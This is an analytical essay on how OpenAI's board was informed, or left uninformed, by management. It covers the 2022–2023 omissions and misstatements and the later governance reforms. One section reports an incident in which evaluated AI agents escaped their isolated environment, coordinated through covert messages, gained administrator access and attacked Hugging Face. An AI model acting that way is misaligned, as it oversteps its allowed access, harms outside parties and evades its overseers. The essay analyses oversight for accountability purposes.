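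Directors don't need to know everything. In one of Leveson's examples, a refinery manager has to know the state of the safety equipment and how well the workers are trained, while the head of the oil company needs a broader but less detailed picture. OpenAI's directors likewise didn't need the test results for each model, but they did need to know whether the company was following its own safety procedures and whether its chief executive controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund. A product launch falls between these cases, which is one reason people still disagree about whether the board should have been told about ChatGPT before its release.

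The thermostat comparison is limited because Altman, unlike a thermometer, could benefit from what he reported. The directors had to supervise him, yet he was also the source of most of their information. Leveson and John Thomas warn in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to finding hazards with this approach, that including a feedback path in a design doesn't guarantee that the feedback will be sent when needed or be accurate. Leveson also writes that her models will probably not be useful in lawsuits, because they do not assign blame to a specific person or group. The models can help explain how OpenAI's directors came to be wrong, but determining whether Altman misled them on purpose requires other evidence.

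### Omission, delay, misstatement and conflicting accounts

Management can filter information by leaving out something the directors need, so that their beliefs stay the same while the company changes. It can also give them correct information too late to use, and until that information arrives, the directors cannot tell a delay from an omission.

A misstatement gives directors a false belief where they would otherwise have a true one or none. It is easier to expose than an omission because it leaves a statement that someone can compare with the facts.

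Managers can also tell different directors different things. A board acts by majority, and directors with different information may vote differently or fail to see that they agree. Leveson notes that when several controllers share a task, their process models have to be consistent. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an automatic warning system and a ground controller gave conflicting advice, and one pilot obeyed the system while the other obeyed the controller. According to Leveson, the aircraft would not have collided if both pilots had obeyed the system or both had obeyed the controller.

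| Incident | Type of filtering | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | Omission before the launch, perhaps delay after it | When management first briefed the board |
| Startup Fund ownership | Omission | Whether Altman thought it worth reporting |
| Private promise to resign | Omission; three directors knew and the others did not | How seriously the three men took it |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Misstatement | Whether Altman knew it was false |
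| India release | Omission | When Altman found out |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Misstatement to Murati, one level below the board | What Kwon had told Altman |
| McCauley's supposed view of Toner | Telling directors different things | Whether Altman said it as reported |

Murati's complaint about the head of human resources involves a different kind of filtering. If Hagey's account is right, Altman pressed Murati not to share her feedback with the directors, which would have left them without a second source to check his reports against. McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" dishonest behaviour, Piedmont Exedra reported. If they were, other managers would have been a less reliable check on what Altman told the board.

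### How much silence tells a director

Directors who hear no bad news usually assume that nothing serious has gone wrong, because someone would have told them. How far they can rely on this assumption depends on how often management reports bad news.

Suppose each period between board meetings has a 30% chance of a serious problem, and management reports 90% of serious problems and never reports one that does not exist. Over 1,000 periods, 300 have a problem, and management reports 270 of them. The directors hear nothing in the other 30, or in the 700 periods without a problem. So when they hear nothing, the chance of a serious problem is 30 in 730, or about 4%, down from 30%, and they can reasonably turn to other business.

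Now suppose that management reports only 20% of serious problems. The directors hear about 60 of the 300. They hear nothing in the other 940 periods, and 240 of those, or about 26%, contain a problem. Silence has barely lowered the chance of a problem from the original 30%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a problem and *r* is the share of problems that management reports, the chance of a problem after silence is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*). As *r* approaches zero, this chance approaches *p*, and directors learn almost nothing from silence.

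Directors have to guess how often management would report a danger. If they assume 90% when the true rate is 20%, they will take silence to mean a 4% chance of danger when the chance is really 26%. They may then skip an inquiry they would have ordered had they known how little management was telling them. If they think the two rates are equally likely, silence leaves the chance at about 16%. Doubt about a manager's candour therefore makes silence less reassuring, even without proof that the manager hid something.

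A single accidental discovery can greatly increase that doubt. Suppose the directors are 80% confident that their chief executive reports nine problems in ten, and allow a 20% chance that he reports only two in ten. Then they learn by chance of a serious problem he left out. The less candid chief executive is eight times as likely to have omitted it, so their confidence that he is candid falls from 80% to about 33%. After a second discovery it is about 6%. This helps to explain why McCauley could take the India release so seriously. The model itself posed little risk, but the breach gave her a reason to wonder what else the directors had not heard about.

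The same arithmetic can favour Altman. Each serious problem a chief executive reports should raise the directors' confidence, and with these numbers three reports would more than make up for two omissions. A fair judgement should therefore count what he told them as well as what he left out. He had spent many hours briefing the directors, they knew of his stake in Helion, and they had seen GPT-4 months before the public did. The published testimony is almost entirely about failures, because lawyers and reporters had little reason to ask about ordinary briefings that went well. Omissions on different subjects also may not come from the same habit, since a chief executive could be open about technical setbacks but secretive about his own interests.

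By autumn 2023, the directors had become much less trusting of Altman. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him, Piedmont Exedra reported. Directors with such doubts can't take much comfort from good news either. If a chief executive would say that a safety body had approved a product whether or not it had, the directors learn nothing when he says so.

### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

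A chief executive can have a reason to withhold information from the board even when he has done nothing wrong. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) considers directors who both advise a chief executive and monitor him. If he tells them more, they can give him better advice, but they can also monitor him more closely, and he may prefer to keep control of his decisions. He therefore weighs the better advice against the closer monitoring when deciding how much to tell them.

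Independent directors are usually tougher monitors, so a chief executive may be more reluctant to share information with them. A reform that makes a board stricter may therefore reduce what it learns. For this reason, Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best choice.

OpenAI's history doesn't fit this prediction very well. The board was friendliest to Altman in 2022, so under the theory he should have been fairly open with it then. Mowshowitz counts five of its nine members as loyal to him, even without Sutskever. His count is generous, since it appears to include Zilis, who says the ChatGPT launch was the first of several things that worried her about Altman. By this count, though, Altman had a dependable majority when ChatGPT came out, when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India and when he described the three enhancements.

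The theory may still explain part of what happened. Even a friendly board can include a few strict members, and a chief executive who briefs the whole board briefs them too. Altman might have expected Toner or McCauley to ask awkward questions that Hoffman would not. He also had reason to be more guarded after three directors left in 2023, leaving a board that was half independent directors. GPT-4 Turbo and the alleged statement about McCauley both date from after those departures, although only the second was a statement to a director.

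A later paper, *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009), uses a model to show that a chief executive's shares and his private benefits have opposite effects on his willingness to share information. Shares encourage openness because he gains if good advice helps the company do well. Private benefits, such as status or autonomy, come to him from running the company but do not go to its owners. They discourage openness because he could lose some of them under closer monitoring. Altman held no shares directly in OpenAI. The company presented this as a safeguard against greed, but in a model of this kind it also removes one of the usual reasons for a chief executive to be open with his board. His small indirect interest through Y Combinator hardly changes that, though he may have wanted good advice because he cared about the mission.

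These are mathematical models of companies with shareholders, so they can suggest a motive but not establish that Altman acted on it. Their remedy, choosing friendlier directors, also suits OpenAI badly. The nonprofit had independent directors so that someone other than management would decide whether the company was serving the public. Friendlier directors might have learned more, but they would have been less likely to use the information against management when they should.

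### What is different about a nonprofit

Schizer, the governance expert who testified for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and exists to pursue a mission rather than profits. The lack of owners affects what its directors can find out as well as whom they serve. A company's owners have their own money at stake, so they have a reason to look for trouble and complain to the board about it. OpenAI's nonprofit had nobody in that position. The public was meant to benefit from its work, but most people had no way of knowing what happened inside the company.

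A listed company also has a share price. The price can be wrong, but it reflects the judgement of many people who study the company without relying on its chief executive alone. If it drops suddenly, directors know to ask questions. OpenAI's nonprofit had no share price. Investors did value its for-profit subsidiary when they bought shares, and they monitored its business. Directors could infer from a high valuation that investors expected large profits, but not whether the DSB had approved a model. ChatGPT could also raise the company's value whether or not anyone had told the board about it.

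Profit is also easier to measure than a mission. Directors who doubt a sales forecast can wait for the accounts, but no single figure shows whether OpenAI is developing AI safely for everyone's benefit. Directors depend more on what managers tell them when they can measure less for themselves.

Like nonprofit directors, the outside directors of large listed companies usually have other jobs, but they can draw on auditors, analysts' reports and questions from big shareholders. OpenAI's outside directors had few such sources and learned of several important matters by accident. McCauley said she had at first been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit because it was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But that structure also kept away people who might have pressed management for answers on the board's behalf.

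### Was the board simply weak?

The directors may instead have known little because they did little to find out. They seldom visited, and Sutskever, who called them inexperienced, said he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer asked how well the two women knew the company's operations. Sutskever replied that they "seemed to have some familiarity" but that he found it hard to assess. The published accounts do not mention any staff who worked for the directors rather than for Altman, or any standing request for a list of upcoming releases.

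Leveson's work partly supports this criticism. She describes how many organisations have moved from oversight, in which managers closely direct the people below them, to "insight", in which they set objectives and leave others to meet them. Accident reports on a lost military satellite and two lost Mars spacecraft found that a poor transition from oversight to insight contributed to the losses. People who delegate still need feedback on how well others are doing the work. OpenAI's directors delegated nearly everything and, as far as the public evidence shows, had not arranged a regular report from the DSB.

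The directors could have improved their position considerably by checking for themselves, even imperfectly. In the example above, when a manager who reports 20% of problems says nothing, there is still a 26% chance that something is wrong. If the directors also make their own inquiries, which would find half of the problems the manager leaves out, and these turn up nothing either, the chance falls to about 15%.

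But the board's weakness explains some incidents better than others. A more active board might have discovered who owned the Startup Fund, since Altman's role was in a public filing. It might have heard about ChatGPT if its members had spent more time in the office. Weakness doesn't explain a false statement, though, because even directors who never visit are entitled to a true answer about what a safety body has approved. With the three enhancements, Toner seems to have done what critics say the board did not, since she found out what the DSB had actually decided.

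A board can also look weaker than it is when management tells it little. Directors who do not know about a project cannot ask good questions about it, and managers who hear few good questions may conclude that the directors are not interested. Toner testified that she "was used to" the board hearing little. This may be because she had received poor answers to her questions, or because she had stopped asking. Minutes of meetings in 2022 would help show which, if they recorded the directors' questions as well as decisions.

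The directors were partly at fault for what they didn't know in 2022 and 2023. The board's weakness probably let the omissions last longer than they should have, but the misstatements, if the accounts of them are accurate, were the fault of whoever made them. Mowshowitz warns against treating the affair as mainly a story of an incompetent board, noting that the board that handled the firing badly is no longer in charge, while Altman still runs OpenAI. That is a good reason to care more about Altman's conduct today, but it doesn't change how much the directors were to blame for their own ignorance.

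### Intent or poor habits

Altman denied under oath that he meant to mislead the board. "That was never my intent", he said of the misunderstandings, according to California Insider. Four witnesses had testified that he lied to them or misled them. When Molo listed the witnesses, Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reported.

People in organisations often unintentionally fail to pass on information, especially when several of them could have done so. Leveson describes a satellite lost because of a typing error in the data loaded into its launch vehicle. Nobody had tested the software with the actual data, because each group assumed another was doing it. She also cites a steelworks where a signal between two departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to fix it. This could explain the silence about ChatGPT, since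 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever may each have thought that telling the board was somebody else's job. It could also explain the silence about India, where Microsoft committed the breach but OpenAI's board needed to hear about it.

Altman could also have had a respectable reason for caution, because Zilis had close ties to Musk and worked for one of his companies. Altman might have worried that she would tell Musk about an unreleased product, although she testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director. But Altman is not reported to have given this reason, and he could have briefed the other outside directors separately. It also would not explain why he kept quiet about the Startup Fund after Zilis left in March 2023.

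A manager with poor reporting habits will forget to pass on good news as well as bad, while one who filters deliberately should hold back mostly bad news. The failure to tell the board about ChatGPT looks like habit, because there was nothing embarrassing about it and a chief executive who wanted to impress his directors would have mentioned it. The India release and the Startup Fund were more awkward to discuss, so silence about them could be either habit or deliberate filtering.

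Honest errors should also sometimes go against what the speaker wants. The three disputed misstatements, about the enhancements, the lawyers' view of GPT-4 Turbo and McCauley's opinion of Toner, all favoured what Altman seems to have wanted at the time. This is some evidence that he intended to mislead, or at least that he heard what he wanted to hear. The evidence is weaker because people remember convenient errors better than inconvenient ones. For example, nobody would have written a memo about Altman telling the directors that a review was unfinished when it was in fact complete.

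Withholding information is more revealing when it follows a complaint. If Zilis is right that the outside directors objected strongly to the ChatGPT launch before she left, Altman had reason to know by March 2023 that they wanted to hear more. He still did not tell them about his ownership of the fund, which they discovered that summer. The earlier objection makes carelessness a weaker excuse, though he might have thought it was only about products. A record of exactly what the directors asked him to do differently would help show whether it was broader.

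An attempt to stop other people from informing the board would be the clearest sign that a manager meant to withhold information, because a manager who is only disorganised has no need to discourage a colleague from talking to the directors. Murati's account of her meetings with Altman and the head of human resources therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets, although the public version unfortunately comes from Hagey's reporting rather than from sworn testimony. A draft board paper from which someone had removed a reference to India would be similarly strong evidence, but nobody has published one.

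On the available evidence, poor habits explain much of what the directors missed, particularly in 2022. The Daily Journal summarised Toner as testifying that directors were "routinely left uninformed" about major developments. Routinely failing to inform a board is bad management, but it differs from deciding to hide a particular fact. The misstatements are harder to attribute to habit. If even one was made knowingly, the directors had good reason to reconsider the innocent explanations for the rest.

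### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

Altman often told the public that the directors could remove him. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying, "The board can fire me. That's important." The directors did fire him. But the power to dismiss a chief executive protects the public only if the directors know when to use it, and OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for much of what they needed to know.

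Economists distinguish between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over it. The person with the information often has real authority, because those with the formal right have little choice but to accept his recommendations. OpenAI's directors had formal authority over the Microsoft agreement in early 2023. If they did not yet know that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval, they could not demand better safeguards as a condition of their votes. In Leveson's terms, the board would be a controller that failed to give a necessary control action because its process model was out of date.

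Directors can deal with most problems by steps less drastic than dismissal. They can ask for a second opinion, postpone a release or tell a chief executive to give up control of a fund. To do any of these, they need to know about the problem while it is still small. Directors who learn of several problems together, long after the events, have fewer options, and by November 2023 the four who voted against Altman thought dismissal was the only one left.

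The threat of dismissal can make the shortage of information worse. A chief executive who expects directors to respond to bad news by questioning whether he should keep his job has more reason to delay the news until he has solved the problem. A board that wants to hear about mistakes early has to convince managers that it will usually respond to an honest report with help, and that it will punish them more for hiding a mistake than for making one.

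The board's use of its power to dismiss Altman also depended on what OpenAI's staff knew. Four votes were enough to remove him, but the directors could not run the company without its staff, nearly all of whom were judging the decision without the evidence behind it. The *STPA Handbook* describes a common flaw in which one part of an organisation can act but lacks the necessary feedback, while another part gets the feedback but cannot act on it. At OpenAI, Murati and other executives had seen much of Altman's conduct at first hand but could not dismiss him, while the directors who could had seen much less of it.

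A new chief executive would not have solved this problem. If Murati or Shear had stayed in the job, the directors would have had someone they trusted more, at least at first, but they would still have relied on that person to tell them about the next unapproved release.

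## What has OpenAI changed in what its board is told?

Since March 2024, OpenAI has set up several ways for its directors to learn about the company without relying on Altman. The strongest is the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who can hold up a model's release until managers answer their questions. Some of the others depend on an employee speaking up, and one only lets a director see what managers have already told other directors.

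In the table, "the company" means OpenAI's for-profit business. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter includes a public purpose. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors.

| Channel | Who reports to whom | Subject | Power to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest policy, strengthened March 2024 | Presumably directors and managers to the board | Outside interests | Unknown |
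| Whistleblower hotline, March 2024 | Employees and contractors to an unnamed recipient | Not specified | None, since reporting is voluntary |
| Safety and Security Committee, independent since September 2024 | Managers to the committee | Safety and security of models | The committee can delay or halt a release |
| Observer rights, October 2025 | The company to the committee's chair | Whatever the company's directors receive | OpenAI's commitment to two attorneys general |
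| Access to staff and research, October 2025 | The company to the nonprofit | What the mission reasonably requires | A contract, with the nonprofit's board deciding disputes |
| Embedded assessors, November 2026 | Outside researchers, in at least one case, to the committee | How models behave and how OpenAI tests them | Assessors can ask for access, but OpenAI decides |

### Disclosure rules and a hotline

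OpenAI announced the first changes on the day it published the WilmerHale findings. It adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous hotline for all employees and contractors, and created more board committees. It described each measure in about a line and did not explain what managers would now have to report.

Of the measures, the conflict policy is the most likely to have alerted the board to Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund, but that depends on its wording. OpenAI's defence was that Altman had no financial interest in the fund, so he might not have had to disclose his ownership unless the policy also covered control of an outside fund. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, found in a September 2026 audit of OpenAI's promises that OpenAI had not disclosed the policy's details.

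With the hotline, an employee who knew about the India release could have reported it without catching a director as she left a meeting. OpenAI did not announce who receives the messages, so it is less certain that a director would have read the report. If they go to the legal or human resources department, a manager still decides what the board hears. Anonymity would also have done little to protect Murati, because many of her complaints concerned her own dealings with Altman and he would have recognised them as hers.

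### A committee that can hold up a release

In May 2024, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee, led by directors Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman, to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The committee was a poor check on what management told the directors about safety, because Altman led management and helped run the committee. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that in September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an "independent Board oversight committee" that could delay launches. Altman is no longer a member, and the chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist.

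The committee's power to delay a release also helps it get information, because managers must bring it the model for approval and it can put off its decision until it has seen enough. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI has not given details of when or why the committee stepped in. Kolter's testimony calls for some caution because he was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath and colleagues could have contradicted him.

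A committee like this would have closed some of the gaps of 2022 and 2023. Its members would have known that they had approved only one GPT-4 enhancement, so Altman could hardly have told them that they had approved three. The committee could have decided for itself whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, regardless of what Altman thought the lawyers had said. It might also have heard about ChatGPT in advance, though managers who expected a minor research preview might have thought it didn't need approval. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that defines what the committee must approve, so the same doubt about whether a release needs approval could arise today.

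### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed for a different plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these commitments, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives them at greater length.

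Under both sets of terms, the Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can halt a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. Directors of either body may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders, when they decide a safety question. The California terms also require the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. OpenAI promised Bonta a copy of the contract but has not published it.

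The committee's authority covers the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates", which do not include Microsoft, the company that ran the India test. If a partner broke a safety agreement today, the committee, despite its veto, would still need somebody at OpenAI to report the breach.

Kolter has an information right that no director had in 2023. As the committee's chair he cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all meetings of that board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly sends its directors and any extra safety information it gives them. This makes it harder for managers to give the two boards different accounts. However, he is entitled only to what the company's directors receive, so if managers leave something out of the board's papers, as they apparently did with the Startup Fund, he will not see it either. The right also would not have stopped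 Altman from misquoting McCauley to Sutskever, if he did, because that was a private conversation.

A clause on resources in the California terms gives the nonprofit a better way to find out what managers have left out. The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Its directors could use this clause to question the staff who test a model. But the decision belongs to the full board, not the Safety and Security Committee, and Altman and every other member of the full board except Kolter also sit on the company's board.

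OpenAI promised to reduce this overlap by having at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, by late October 2026. When Not For Private Gain checked in September, OpenAI had not named one. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

A director who serves only the nonprofit has fewer loyalties to balance, but managers can more easily leave that director uninformed. Under the terms, only the committee's chair has the right to attend the company's meetings and receive its papers. Unless OpenAI extends that right, the second nonprofit-only director would know less about the company than most colleagues, despite being more independent.

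The California terms also deal with OpenAI's odd practice of counting Altman as an independent director. Most of the company's directors must now be independent, and nobody who works for OpenAI can count as independent. The company's board still judges whether other ties, such as a customer relationship, compromise a director's independence.

Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy committee must now be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter. An official who meets both groups could notice if managers had told the state something they had not told the directors. Nothing about the content of these meetings is public.

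Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan, though still contrary to its charitable mission. By September 2026 the campaign was mainly worried about whether the committee had the capacity to oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. The campaign also quoted Taylor's trial testimony that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

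Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. The worry about staff is still well founded, because directors without staff to read the data will depend on managers' summaries, however much data they request.

### The Hugging Face incident

A serious failure in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. They got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain.

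OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the 27 June alert, which comes from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal server | Nobody, as far as is known |
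| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | One internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff, who trace it to agents using the message board and decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails | The leaders handling the incident, who do not know about the message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as is known |
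| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI has not yet connected it with its own models |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to the attack | The security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public, and by now the Safety and Security Committee |

The committee knew by 21 July. That day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new controls it had put on its research systems and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed when it first told the committee, or whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier signs. Not For Private Gain looked into the same question in September and could not answer it.

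The committee's part-time directors probably had not heard about them. Neither the team that saw the messages in May nor the staff who handled the alert in June had told even the leaders of the July response about the message board.

If so, the failure differs from those of 2022 and 2023. The warnings stopped several levels below Altman, among people who had not understood what they meant, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he knew of them and kept them from the directors. Kolter's right to see the company's board papers would not have helped, since the company's directors presumably knew no more than he did.

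The power to halt releases would not have helped either, because the model that drove the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It might never have come before the committee for approval. The committee also has formal authority over how OpenAI develops models, but its most practical way of getting information is to withhold approval, which does not help when nobody is asking it to approve the model.

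Directors would not expect to hear that one agent had left a note on a server in May. By 5 July, however, agents had gained administrator access to an internal system and then overloaded it until it failed, and OpenAI was about to restart the same kind of evaluation. A committee responsible for safety during development could reasonably have expected to be told before the restart. It might have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, and the team that had noticed the messages in May could have answered.

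OpenAI deserves some credit for what it did afterwards. It announced its role a day after making the connection, published a 37-page technical report within weeks and admitted that its staff had missed earlier signs. It also said it was still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

The outside review of the incident will not show what the directors knew. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins after both missed warnings. The Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's own review, which should have examined what the committee itself knew.

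Government investigators may find out more. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and urges investigators to examine managers' decisions as well as the models' behaviour. One of those attorneys general, Bonta, is also a party to the agreement that sets out the committee's powers. The minutes of the committee's meetings between May and July would show what managers had told it.

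### Assessors inside the company

After the attack, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They study how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring would catch misconduct.

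Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* provides the clearest public evidence that findings will reach directors. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute directly to the committee. OpenAI's announcement describes common protocols for oversight and disputes, so the other three may have similar arrangements. Goodfire's work seems least likely to reach the board, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

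OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information before publication. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a problem in such a model, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, the directors would learn about it without the public knowing. The board is better informed under this arrangement, but outsiders cannot judge whether the directors acted on a warning.

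Apollo has different terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm a point. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain Apollo's working conditions an essential part of the agreement.

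OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed, but that is no reason to make directors wait. Transluce's published terms set no date for delivering its findings to the committee, so managers could have weeks to prepare a response before the directors read them.

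Critics mostly object to how little the assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. McCauley learned about the India release from this kind of unplanned approach.

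OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Its first pilot lasts only six weeks, from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. The pilot is still an improvement for the directors, who until recently had no assessor of this kind reporting to them.

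Employees may also be wary of speaking up. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI fired three safety staff in October 2026 who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three responded to allegations about the firings in a public letter, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a statement. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that examined the attack. Whoever is right about the reasons, some of their former colleagues will probably be more hesitant to take a concern to an assessor or a director.

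OpenAI presents the assessors as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention the stronger promise Altman made in September.

None of the four announced assessments covers what managers tell the directors. An outside auditor could check this by comparing the incidents staff had logged with the papers the directors had received, and report what was missing. The directors would need to choose the auditor and receive its reports themselves. The California terms already call for an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors at the company, which would be a natural recipient, but in September Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee existed.
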